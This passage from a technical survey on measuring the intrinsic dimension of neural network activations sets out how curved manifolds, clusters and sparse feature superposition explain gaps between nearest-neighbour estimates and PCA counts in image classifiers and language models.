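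Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this to images, because they regard pixel values as rounded measurements of continuous light, whereas words have no such continuum between them. But there are also only finitely many digital images of a fixed size, so their dimension is zero too if the definition is taken literally.

### What the theorem leaves open

Both results concern the limit as distances shrink to zero, whereas nearest-neighbour methods use the distances between actual neighbours. The inequality between the two probabilities holds at every distance, but it limits only their sizes. The estimate depends on how steeply they rise with distance, so the inequality doesn't limit it.

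A linear layer can raise the estimate without changing the dimension. For example, multiplying the kth direction of the flat cloud with variances 1/k by $\sqrt{k}$ gives every direction a variance of 1. This map is Lipschitz, since it stretches no distance by more than a factor of 64. The dimension stays 4,096, but the TwoNN estimate from 10,000 points rises from about 110 to about 380. Schulte and Rügamer similarly link the rise in estimates for real networks to the spread of variance across directions, which they measure with an entropy.

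The example supports their warning that a rise in the estimate does not mean a rise in intrinsic dimension, but not their stronger claim that the estimates are "not at all indicative" of the underlying dimension. The tests on spheres show that TwoNN comes within a few per cent of the true dimension when that dimension is low, the variances are similar and there are many points. The zero-dimension result is not an objection to using TwoNN under these conditions either. A billion separate points spread evenly over a sheet have an exact dimension of 0, but they are effectively two-dimensional at any distance much larger than their spacing.

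The theorem also applies less directly to transformers than to image classifiers such as ResNet-34, where researchers use the activations of a whole layer. In a language model they usually keep only the last token's activations, which depend on the previous layer's activations at all positions. The theorem limits the dimension of all those activations taken together, but the dimension of the last token's activations alone can still grow as attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt. Many vision transformers, for example, collect information about the image in an extra token that starts out identical for every image. Its activation cloud is a single point at the input, with dimension 0, and any later variation must come from the other tokens.

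## Curved manifolds that span many linear directions

If a layer's activations lie on a strongly curved surface, a low nearest-neighbour estimate and a high PCA count can both be correct. Ansuini and colleagues inferred such curvature from the gap between the two estimates, as did Basile and colleagues, but flat clouds can also produce a gap. In principle, a curved surface with only ten coordinates can produce a gap close to the hundredfold one in language models. Whether real layers have such surfaces depends largely on how their curved features combine.

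### Units tuned to a position

Consider a layer in which each unit responds most strongly to one position on a circle. A unit that prefers the angle α has the activation

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(\theta-\alpha)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

when the input is at angle θ. Let the tuning width σ be 0.1 radian, or about 6 degrees, and let the preferred angles cover the circle evenly. As θ moves round the circle, one small group of units after another becomes active. A single angle fixes all the activations, so the activation cloud is a closed curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

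De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, used three steps to calculate the spectrum of such curves for populations of neurons in the brain.

1. Apart from a constant that centring removes, the covariance of two units depends only on the difference δ between their preferred angles. It is proportional to $\exp(-\delta^2/4\sigma^2)$.
2. Because this covariance is the same all the way round the circle, the principal components are sine and cosine waves. The variance of a wave with k cycles is the Fourier transform of the covariance at frequency k, which is proportional to $\exp(-\sigma^2 k^2)$, or $\exp(-0.01k^2)$ for this width.
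3. Each frequency from 1 upwards supplies two components, a sine and a cosine. Frequencies 1 to 13 hold 94.1% of the variance, and adding both waves of frequency 14 brings the total above 95%.

The 95% PCA count is therefore 28, although the curve has only one intrinsic dimension. Halving the tuning width would double this count. The threshold matters much less here than for a power law, because the variances fall gently at first and then very steeply. The 90% count is 23, the 99% count is 36 and the participation ratio is 24.

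With two circular positions instead of one, the surface is a torus. Each component has two frequencies, and its variance is proportional to $\exp(-0.01(k_1^2+k_2^2))$. To reach 95% of the total variance, PCA must keep the roughly 940 components whose frequency pairs lie within about 17.3 of the origin. A 63 by 63 grid of units, spaced one tuning width apart, is fine enough to produce this result. Three positions would require about 32,000 components, far more than the width of any language model discussed so far.

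De and Chaudhuri proved that the linear dimension of such surfaces grows at least exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. In one of their examples, with broad tuning to eight coordinates, the 95% count exceeds 600,000. They found the same exponential growth when each unit's response is a product of one factor per coordinate, even if the factors are S-shaped curves that are active over much of their range. Narrow tuning is therefore not the only way to get a high linear dimension.

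Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a ring like this in recordings from mouse neurons that track the direction of the head. The ring has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but it is twisted so that its linear dimension is much larger. De and Chaudhuri expect the gap between the two dimensions to be fairly small for such cells, because their tuning is broad, and much larger for neurons that respond to a small fraction of possible stimuli.

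### Quadratic bending

Much simpler surfaces can also span many directions. Suppose that d coordinates locate a point on the surface and that every activation is a sum of linear and quadratic terms in those coordinates. There are d linear terms and d(d + 1)/2 quadratic ones, counting squares and products of pairs. The surface can therefore span up to

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2} = \frac{d(d+3)}{2}$$

directions. For d = 18, the TwoNN estimate for the last hidden layer of VGG-16, that comes to 189. The 90% PCA count for the same layer was about 200.

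However, a direction adds to a 90% count only if it has enough variance. Suppose the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the linear terms have equal variances, and the quadratic terms are uncorrelated and also have equal variances. If the quadratic terms together hold a share w of the total variance, and each has less variance than a linear term, then the 90% count is

$$d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2} \cdot \frac{w - 0.1}{w}$$

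for any w of at least 0.1, rounded up.

| Quadratic terms' share of variance | 90% count, 18 coordinates | 90% count, 20 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 20 |
| 20% | 104 | 125 |
| 50% | 155 | 188 |
| 70% | 165 | 200 |

With 18 coordinates, the 90% count cannot exceed 171, even if all 189 directions have the same variance. Twenty coordinates are enough for a count of 200, and they are compatible with a TwoNN estimate of 18 because TwoNN tends to be slightly too low in this range. But the quadratic terms would then need 70% of the variance, which is more than mild bending. Mild bending, with 20% of the variance in the quadratic terms, explains about a sixfold gap, but the observed gap is elevenfold.

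Language model activations would require terms of higher degree. A surface described by ten coordinates spans at most 65 linear directions if it has only linear and quadratic terms. To span 1,000, it needs every term up to the fourth degree.

A network plausibly bends its representations in this way so that the next layer can recover nonlinear functions of the quantity they encode. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that the next layer begins with a linear operation, which can only compute weighted sums of activations. If the activations encode a quantity z along a straight line, that operation can recover z but not z². If the curve also bends through a direction proportional to z², the operation can recover z² too. The curve needs p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree p available in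 this way while keeping all the activation vectors the same length.

### How slowly a smooth surface's spectrum can fall

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, proved a limit on how slowly the spectrum of a curved surface can fall. If the surface is smooth and d-dimensional, the nth largest variance must eventually fall faster than

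$$n^{-(1+2/d)} .$$

A torus with d circular coordinates shows where the exponent comes from.

1. Each component is a wave with a frequency along every coordinate. Let q be the length of this list of frequencies, treated as a vector, and suppose the variance falls as $q^{-\beta}$.
2. The number of waves with frequency below q grows as $q^d$. The wave of rank n therefore has a frequency proportional to $n^{1/d}$, and its variance falls as $n^{-\beta/d}$.
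3. On a smooth surface, the activations change at a finite rate as the coordinates change. Differentiating a wave multiplies its variance by $q^2$, and the number of waves with frequencies close to q grows as $q^{d-1}$. The total variance of the rate of change is therefore proportional to
$$\int q^2 \, q^{-\beta} \, q^{d-1} \, dq ,$$
which is finite only if β is greater than d + 2.
4. Dividing by d shows that β/d must be greater than 1 + 2/d.

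A network of linear maps and ReLU units meets the condition in step 3, because it is Lipschitz.

The limit weakens as the dimension rises. The table gives the slowest permitted decay and the 99% PCA count of a 4,096-unit layer whose spectrum is a pure power law with that exponent. A slightly steeper spectrum, which the theorem allows, would have nearly the same count.

| Intrinsic dimension | Limiting exponent | 99% PCA count at that exponent |
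|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 60 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1,229 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3,225 |

A smooth surface with ten coordinates can have a 99% count in the thousands. The exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 that Jha and Reagen measured in language models are compatible with smooth surfaces of 10 to 20 dimensions. Curvature may therefore produce a slowly decaying spectrum, so the two need not be rival explanations.

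However, flat clouds can have the same spectra. A fitted exponent also cannot reveal the intrinsic dimension, because the theorem applies only to the far end of the spectrum. The tuned torus obeys the limit for two dimensions but still needs 940 components, because its variances fall slowly over the first few hundred ranks. For the same reason, the exponents below 1 that some researchers found in language models do not rule out a smooth surface. A smooth surface could not keep such an exponent over infinitely many ranks, but a layer has only finitely many.

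Neuroscientists disagree about what similar spectra mean in the brain. Stringer and colleagues found an exponent close to 1 in the visual cortex of mice viewing natural scenes, and *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports a similar value for macaques, though from only 166 neurons. A review, *The fractal brain*, interprets the mouse spectrum as a sign of a smooth manifold. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* concludes instead that visual responses to natural images lie on a flat manifold with about 150 dimensions. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* points out that the spectrum itself is hard to measure in noisy recordings with more neurons than trials.

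The brain may not need smooth responses. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, proved that a large population can encode a stimulus well even when its responses are not smooth and are highly sensitive to small disturbances. A common argument for smoothness is that this sensitivity would be too great. They attribute the observed power law to a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency.

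### Effects on nearest-neighbour estimates

Nearest-neighbour methods need the surface to be flat only out to the neighbours they use, so weak curvature hardly affects them. If the surface bends noticeably between neighbours, the estimate can be too high or too low.

On the tuned torus it is too high. Let Δ be the distance between two inputs, measured in radians along the surface. The squared distance between their activations is proportional to

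$$1 - e^{-u}, \qquad u = \frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2} .$$

For inputs much closer than the tuning width, the distance between activations is proportional to Δ. For inputs several widths apart, the active units are almost entirely different, and the distance is close to its maximum however far apart the inputs are. A large change in Δ then barely changes the distance between activations, so the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is close to 1, as it is in high dimensions. In d dimensions, the exponent that TwoNN estimates is

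$$d \cdot \frac{e^u - 1}{u}$$

at the neighbours' distance, which is always more than d.

Averaging over the random distances to the nearest neighbours gives the expected estimates for the two-dimensional torus:

| Number of points | TwoNN estimate (calculated) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.03 |
| 500 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 |

When points are few, strong curvature raises the nearest-neighbour estimate, which narrows the gap between it and the PCA estimate. A surface folded back on itself can have the same effect, since some of a point's nearest neighbours may lie on another fold.

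A sphere shows the opposite bias. On a d-dimensional sphere of radius 1, the number of points at a straight-line distance r from a given point is proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{4}\right)^{(d-2)/2} .$$

The term in brackets has no effect when d is 2. In higher dimensions it reduces the number of distant points, because the sphere closes up on the far side, so the estimate is too low. This contributes to the values of about 9.4 that Ong and colleagues obtained for a 10-dimensional sphere.

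*Unsupervised learning universal critical behavior via the intrinsic dimension* (Mendes-Santos, Turkeshi and colleagues, 2020) uses TwoNN for curved data because it relies on only two neighbours, so the data need to be flat and evenly spread only within a very small region. But for a curved 20-dimensional surface sampled with a few thousand inputs, that region is still a large fraction of the data cloud's width, so the surface is unlikely to look flat within it.

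### Curvature measured across layers

Kaufman and Azencot (2023) made the most direct measurements of curvature in image classifiers, in *Data Representations Study of Latent Image Manifolds*. They studied six networks from the VGG and ResNet families, each trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs.

Curvature is local, and different photographs are too far apart for measuring it, so Kaufman and Azencot made 1,024 near-copies of each image. They split each colour channel into components with a singular value decomposition and removed every combination of the ten components with the smallest singular values. They then passed the copies through the network and fitted a quadratic surface to the activations at each layer. The second derivatives of this surface give its principal curvatures, which measure how sharply it bends away from its tangent space. For example,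 a sphere of radius r has a principal curvature of 1/r in every direction.

In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average absolute curvature rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. It increased sharply in the first layers, stayed at around 0.1 through most of the network and jumped again at the last layer. All six networks had a similar profile. Kaufman and Azencot take this to confirm Ansuini and colleagues' conjecture that the data lie on a highly curved surface.

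Their comparison of curvature with the gap supports the conjecture less well. At each layer of ResNet-18, they computed the difference between the 90% PCA count and the TwoNN estimate, divided by the TwoNN estimate. This relative difference did not correlate with curvature. For instance, it was large in both of the first two layers, while curvature started low and then rose steeply. Towards the end of the network, the relative difference and curvature were weakly inversely related.

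Training also affects curvature and the PCA count differently. In untrained VGG networks, curvature fell to almost zero in the last layers, whereas Ansuini and colleagues found that the PCA count in VGG-16 had much the same profile with random weights as after training. If curvature determined the PCA count, we would expect them to change together.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons:

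- Curvature depends on scale. Doubling every activation in a layer halves its curvature but leaves the PCA count and the TwoNN estimate unchanged. A fairer comparison would multiply the curvature by the width of the activation cloud.
- The near-copies differ only in faint details of one image. They show how the network bends a tiny patch around that image, while PCA and TwoNN depend on the distances between different images.

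Average curvature does not determine the linear dimension, even if it is measured perfectly. A twisted curve that spans dozens of dimensions can have the same curvature at every point as a circle, which lies in a plane.

### Curved features in language models

In language models, researchers have mostly looked for curvature in the representations of single concepts, or features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, which write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. The activations also varied along a further direction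 with the strength of the feature, so the whole shape was closer to a cone.

Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use these circles for calendar arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues moved the representation of a day to another point on the circle, the models' answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" changed to match.

Modell and colleagues plotted the same kind of data in three dimensions and found that the circles also bend out of their plane. The representations of colours, dates and years follow curves that span at least three principal components. In GPT-2, the positions of the years along their curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

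Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, give the most detailed account of such a curve. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, which requires the model to track the number of characters since the last line break. They averaged the activations after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, for counts from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the activations within this six-dimensional subspace was enough to change where the model broke the line.

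They explain the six dimensions as a compromise. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that ripples through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones apart. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its nearest neighbours along the curve and repelled by the rest, and the points settled into the same rippled shape. With more points and a shorter range of attraction, the curve bends more sharply and approaches a space-filling curve.

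*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a method that finds every function of a concept that a linear map can read from the activations. Modell used it on Llama 2-7B and found that the release dates of songs, films and books lie on a curve, and locations in the United States on a two-dimensional sheet. Modell analysed five such functions for dates and 32 for locations, and many of the location functions picked out individual states.

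| Feature | Model | Intrinsic dimension | Linear dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days and months | Mistral 7B | 1 | 2 for the circle, 3 with its bending |
| Years 1900–1999 | GPT-2 | 1 | at least 3 |
| Characters since the line break | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 6 for 95% of variance |
| Characters left in the line | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1 | 2 for 92% of variance |
| Release date | Llama 2-7B | 1 | 5 analysed |
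| Location in the United States | Llama 2-7B | 2 | 32 analysed |

The intrinsic dimensions in this table were inferred from the concepts rather than estimated with nearest neighbours. They are also correct only if the features are continuous, which is doubtful for the best-known example, the weekday circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether any activations lie between the days on this circle. They collected 49,678 passages of ordinary text ending in the name of a day, and in Llama-3.1-8B the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

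Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the representation towards the next day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this but measured a shift of at most 6.3 degrees for times of day, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early-layer activation steadily round the fitted circle, the model's later activations changed little near each day and quickly in between. The model therefore seems to represent the days as seven separate states, and the circle through them is an interpolation.

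Character counts are whole numbers too, but their curve is more nearly continuous. Probes trained to read the count from the activations had a typical error of 5 characters, so the representations of neighbouring counts overlap. Because of this spread, a nearest-neighbour estimate on individual activations, rather than on the averages, would probably be well above 1.

### From one feature to a whole layer

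An activation cloud can contain a curved feature without being strongly curved overall. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens with the same character count, which removes the other variation between those tokens. The six components hold 95% of the variance of these averages, but that variance may be a small part of the layer's total. Sparse autoencoders likewise isolate one group of directions and discard the rest. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features with more than one dimension, and they could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

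How the features combine matters even more. Modell models an activation vector as a sum

$$x = \phi_1(z_1) + \phi_2(z_2) + \dots + \phi_m(z_m) + \eta ,$$

where each $\phi_i$ traces the curve or surface for one concept $z_i$ and η stands for everything else. If the concepts vary independently and their subspaces do not overlap, the intrinsic dimensions add up, and so do the linear dimensions. The ratio for the whole layer then cannot exceed the largest ratio for a single part. Ten curves like the one for character count would have an intrinsic dimension of 10 and a linear dimension of about 60. One circle together with 198 straight features would have 199 and 200. Overlapping subspaces would make the linear dimension smaller still.

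For example, Mendes-Santos and colleagues studied data from the XY model of magnetism, in which each atom carries an arrow that can turn freely in a plane. The data record the cosine and sine of each arrow's angle. At high temperature the arrows point in independent directions, so the intrinsic dimension equals the number of arrows and the linear dimension is twice that.

Multiplying features can make a manifold span far more linear directions than its intrinsic dimension. Take ten independent angles and 1,024 units, and let each unit's activation be a product of ten factors, one for each angle, where each factor is either the cosine or the sine of that angle. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such products, one for each unit. The activations are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the participation ratio is 1,024 and the 99% PCA count is 1,014. The intrinsic dimension is still 10, and a calculation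 like the one for the torus gives a TwoNN estimate of about 14 from 10,000 points. Both PCA figures are therefore about 70 times the TwoNN estimate. If each angle had its own cosine unit and sine unit instead, the ten angles would span only 20 directions.

Curvature can therefore explain most of a hundredfold gap if features multiply, but only a small part of it if they add and are individually no more curved than the ones found so far. Gurnee and colleagues observed one case of addition near the end of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. This arrangement makes the decision to break the line a simple linear one. A network's nonlinear steps can also multiply features, but these studies did not measure how much of a layer's variance the products carry.

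## Clusters and unions of low-dimensional pieces

A low nearest-neighbour estimate and a high PCA count can also both be correct when the activations don't lie on a curved surface. The activations may form many flat, low-dimensional pieces that lie in different places and point in different directions. A nearest-neighbour method then estimates the dimension of a single piece, while PCA counts the directions needed to capture most of the variance across all of them.

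### Flat clusters with scattered centres

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clusters of ten points each, and each cluster is a round Gaussian cloud in ten dimensions. The cluster centres are all equally far apart, so they span 999 directions. Half the total variance comes from differences between centres and half from variation within clusters.

The centres' variance is then spread evenly over 999 directions. A 99% PCA count leaves out at most 1% of the total variance, which is at most 2% of the centres' half. The count must therefore be at least 98% of 999, which rounds up to 980. Variation within the clusters can raise it further. If the clusters vary in different directions, they have 10,000 directions in total, more than enough to span a layer of 4,096 units.

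Points in different clusters are typically 1.4 times as far apart as points in the same cluster, so nearly every point has its two nearest neighbours in its own cluster, and TwoNN should return a value near 10. The approximation for flat Gaussian clouds gives estimates of 6.8 with ten points per cluster, 8.3 with 100 and 9.0 with 1,000. With ten points per cluster, the 99% PCA count is more than 140 times the TwoNN estimate.

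The low estimate depends on the neighbourhood scale. Each point has only nine others in its cluster, so an estimate based on the 32nd and 64th neighbours uses distances to points in other clusters. These distances are nearly equal because the cluster centres are equally spaced, and a similar calculation gives an estimate above 100.

Centres spread this evenly would also produce a high participation ratio, about 2,200 if the clusters point in random directions in a layer of 4,096 units. Lee and colleagues found participation ratios below the TwoNN estimates in the Pythia models. If Pythia's activations form clusters, the centres must be spread much more widely along a few directions than along the rest.

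### Prompts that end in the same word

In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) tested how clusters affect nearest-neighbour estimates in language models. They suspected that prompts ending in the same word form a cluster, so they varied the number of different final words while keeping the number of prompts fixed.

Osman and colleagues built eleven data sets of 10,000 prompts each. Each prompt consisted of three complete sentences from Wikipedia and part of a fourth, cut off after a noun. The data sets had 1, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 different final nouns. Within a data set, every noun ended the same number of prompts, and the text before the noun was always different.

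One study applied GRIDE to the last token's activations from every layer of Qwen3-8B, at six neighbourhood scales with k from 16 to 512. At each scale, GRIDE compares a point's distances to its kth and (k/2)th nearest neighbours.

Let n be the number of different nouns and m = N/n the number of prompts per noun. A point has m − 1 others with the same final noun. If these are its nearest neighbours, three cases follow:

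- When k is less than m, both neighbours can belong to the same noun, and the estimate describes how one noun's activations vary with context.
- When k is at least m but k/2 is less than m, the farther neighbour must belong to another noun while the nearer one can still belong to the same noun.
- When k/2 is at least m, both neighbours belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how different nouns are arranged.

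The estimate therefore starts to leave the single-word regime at k = m, or equivalently n = N/k nouns, and has left it completely at k = 2m. The rule has no fitted parameters, and for 10,000 prompts it predicts the following transitions.

| Scale k | Transition starts (nouns) | Transition ends (nouns) | Data set in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 625 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 32 | 313 | 625 | 500 |
| 64 | 156 | 313 | 250 |
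| 128 | 78 | 156 | 100 |
| 256 | 39 | 78 | 50 |
| 512 | 20 | 39 | 25 |

The measurements matched. At every scale, the data sets split into a group with low estimates and a group with high ones, with one data set in between. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against k/m, the curves for all six scales overlapped and rose between k/m = 1 and k/m = 2. The match was noisier in the last layer.

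The transition also occurred at the predicted point in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It appeared again in Qwen3-8B when MLE replaced GRIDE and when the analysis included other kinds of word, such as verbs and adjectives. All the prompts came from English Wikipedia.

Data sets with more distinct final nouns gave lower estimates in the single-word regime but higher estimates beyond the transition, though the increase levelled off. The curves for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical. At k = 512, at least 99.4% of a point's neighbours must come from other nouns in the first of these data sets, and at least 99.8% in the second.

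Osman and colleagues conjecture that estimates are higher with fewer nouns because having more prompts per noun captures more of each noun's variation. This explanation suggests that, at a fixed k/m, the estimate should rise with the number of prompts per noun, but the curves coincide.

A simpler explanation is that distant neighbours usually make the estimate too low, and the error grows as the neighbourhood covers more of a noun's cloud. For a typical point in a round 20-dimensional cloud, the estimate would fall from roughly 15 when the neighbourhood covers 1% of the cloud to about 5 when it covers 80%.

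To check whether prompts with the same final noun cluster, Osman and colleagues measured the fraction of each point's m − 1 nearest neighbours that shared its noun. This fraction was close to 1 in early and middle layers for every data set. It fell in later layers, most when there were many nouns, to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the last few. Without clustering it would be about 1/n, or 0.0004 for 2,500 nouns, so the clusters overlap near the output but do not disappear.

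The rule can change conclusions about language. In a comparison at k = 128, nouns had higher estimates than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns, with about four prompts each, and only about 43 prepositions, with about 230 each. The neighbours used in the estimate therefore came from different words for nouns, but mostly from the same word for prepositions. When both samples had 25 words with 400 prompts per word, prepositions had the higher estimates.

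TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so if at least three prompts end in the same word, a point and both its neighbours can share that final word. The artificial grammar that Lee and colleagues used has 50 words in each category. If its sentences end in a word from one of these categories, each final word occurs about 200 times among 10,000 sentences, and TwoNN would measure the variation among activations that share a final word. In ordinary text, some final words recur many times and others occur once, so the estimate would mix this variation with variation between different final words.

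Osman and colleagues did not report PCA counts, so their experiment shows how clusters change the nearest-neighbour estimate but not how much clusters contribute to the gap between it and the PCA estimate. Their contribution could in principle be large, because the centres of 2,500 nouns can span up to 2,499 of the 4,096 dimensions in a layer of Qwen3-8B.

### Separate manifolds in image data

The idea that data occupy several separate pieces appeared earlier in research on images. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argued in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* that a collection of images is a union of disconnected manifolds with different dimensions. For example, one can imagine gradually changing any handwritten 2 into any other 2, but changing a 2 into an 8 would probably produce intermediate shapes that are neither.

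They tested for disconnected pieces with networks that generate images from random numbers. Such a network is a continuous function, and they proved that a continuous function can't turn a connected set of inputs into a disconnected set of images. If the real images are disconnected, several small generators should do better than one. They compared a single generator with a separate one for each class, using the same total computation, and with separate generators for randomly chosen groups of images. The table gives the distance between generated and real images (the FID score, where lower is better).

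| Images | One generator | One per random group | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.1 | 23.7 | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 77.6 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 146.7 | 154.7 | 133.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 145.0 | 146.5 | 209.9 |

Generators for single classes were clearly best on three of the five collections. The results for SVHN were too variable to show which approach was better, and Brown and colleagues attribute the poor results of single-class generators on CIFAR-100 to the small number of images per class. With another type of generator, using a separate one for each class beat using one for all classes on every collection except CIFAR-100. The evidence is indirect, because a single class might be easier to generate even if it were connected to the others.

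Brown and colleagues then applied MLE to each class separately. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN, by more than random sampling could explain.

When data sets of different dimension are pooled, the estimate can be much closer to the lower dimension. Brown and colleagues used a generator with 120 adjustable inputs to make 64,000 images of golden retrievers, whose estimated dimension was 22. They made another 64,000 with all but one of the inputs set to zero, and the estimate was 3. For the two sets together, it was 5.

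The formula explains why. TwoNN, and the version of MLE that Brown and colleagues used, average the logarithms of distance ratios over all points and then invert the result. If the pieces are far enough apart that neighbours always belong to the same piece, the pooled estimate satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \sum_j \frac{f_j}{\hat d_j},$$

where $f_j$ is the share of points in piece j and $\hat d_j$ is the estimate for that piece alone. Two equal shares with estimates of 22 and 3 give 5.3. A few low-dimensional points can therefore pull the estimate down a long way. If 90% of points lie on 50-dimensional pieces and 10% on two-dimensional ones, the result is about 15.

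By contrast, Schulte and Rügamer note that the Hausdorff dimension, one standard definition, gives a union the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece. Under that definition, the last example has 50 dimensions, so the estimate of 15 is too low even if the estimator measures every piece perfectly.

Brown and colleagues studied images rather than activations, though one might expect a classifier to separate its classes even more. Separate classes are unlikely to explain the low estimate for VGG-16 the way the final words did for Qwen3-8B. Ansuini and colleagues used about 2,000 images, roughly two from each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, so a typical image's second neighbour had to come from another category. A TwoNN estimate of 18 means that the second neighbour was typically only about 6% farther away than the first. If each image had one partner from its own category much closer than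 any other image, the ratio of the two distances would be larger and the estimate lower.

### Clusters in language-model embeddings

In 2021, Cai and colleagues identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds in the activations of BERT and similar models. They argued that the activations are strongly anisotropic as a whole but have an isotropic (evenly spread) structure once one accounts for the clusters. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) credits them as the first to identify such manifolds in language model activations.

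Later, *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy* (2021) divided the activations into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean. This made the activations almost isotropic in BERT and RoBERTa but left them far from isotropic in GPT-2. Only the GPT-2 result contradicts Cai and colleagues, possibly because they used a different measure, cosine similarity. Either way, isotropy within clusters doesn't imply a low dimension, since a round cloud can have any number of dimensions.

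A model's input token vectors also seem to form pieces of different dimension. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) describes the 32,016 token vectors of Llemma-7B, which lie in a 4,096-dimensional space, as a union of pieces with at most 14 dimensions each. The dimension is below 5 at a few tokens. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) applied PCA to the 1,200 nearest neighbours of individual tokens and counted the components needed to reach a variance threshold. Tokens with lower counts tended to have neighbours related in meaning, though the absolute counts depended on the threshold and the number of neighbours.

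Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted a model much like the 1,000-cluster example to real activations. Their model divides a layer's activations into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 Gaussian regions. Each region has its own centre and its own ten directions, and every unit has independent noise. They trained it on 100 million activations per layer from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

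Each region in Gemma tended to contain uses of a single token, especially when there were many regions. Most regions in Llama covered broad themes, such as films, even when there were 32,000 regions. Clusters therefore need not correspond to words in every model. Prompts ending in the same noun could still be nearest neighbours within a broader region.

These fits don't establish that the local dimension is 10, because Shafran and colleagues chose that number as a compromise between detail and the compute needed for training. The fits also don't show that the regions are isolated. Neighbouring regions often had related meanings and together covered a wider concept such as emotions. Many small flat patches can approximate a single curved surface, so a good fit is compatible with either separate pieces or one curved surface. The pieces are separate only if there are gaps between them, like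 those that Gupta and colleagues found between the days of the week.

### Sparse combinations of features

A layer might also represent each input by adding a few directions from a large collection, each standing for one feature of the input. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement by four numbers, each much larger than the one before: the numbers of active features, neurons, total features and possible combinations of active features.

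Suppose each input activates 20 of 10,000 features, with variable strengths, in a layer of 4,096 units. All inputs with the same 20 active features lie in one 20-dimensional subspace, so the activations lie in a union of such subspaces. If all features are used equally often and their directions are random, the variance spreads over the whole layer, and PCA needs thousands of components to capture 99% of it.

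Nearest-neighbour estimates would be about 20 only if a point's neighbours had the same active features. But there are about 4 × 10⁶¹ ways to choose 20 features from 10,000. If all choices are equally likely, two inputs share 0.04 active features on average. Among 10,000 inputs, a typical input has about seven others that share two of its active features, and only about one input in 13 has another that shares three. Collecting more data would not help, because two inputs would still almost never have the same 20 active features.

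When two inputs have almost no features in common and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, the squared distance between the inputs is close to the sum of their squared lengths. The nearest neighbours of most points are therefore inputs whose active features happen to be weak. If the feature strengths follow the positive half of a normal distribution, a rough calculation gives a TwoNN estimate of about 80, compared with 20 dimensions for a piece and 4,096 for the layer.

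Research on separating data into subspaces faced the same problem. *Greedy Subspace Clustering* (2014) points out that a point's closest neighbours do not necessarily belong in its group, and instead looks for neighbours that seem to lie on the same subspace.

With more active features, the subspaces become still harder to detect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that, by the central limit theorem, a sum of sparse features looks more Gaussian as the number of features grows. A union of subspaces could therefore resemble one flat Gaussian cloud, for which TwoNN would estimate a dimension of about 380 in a layer of this size.

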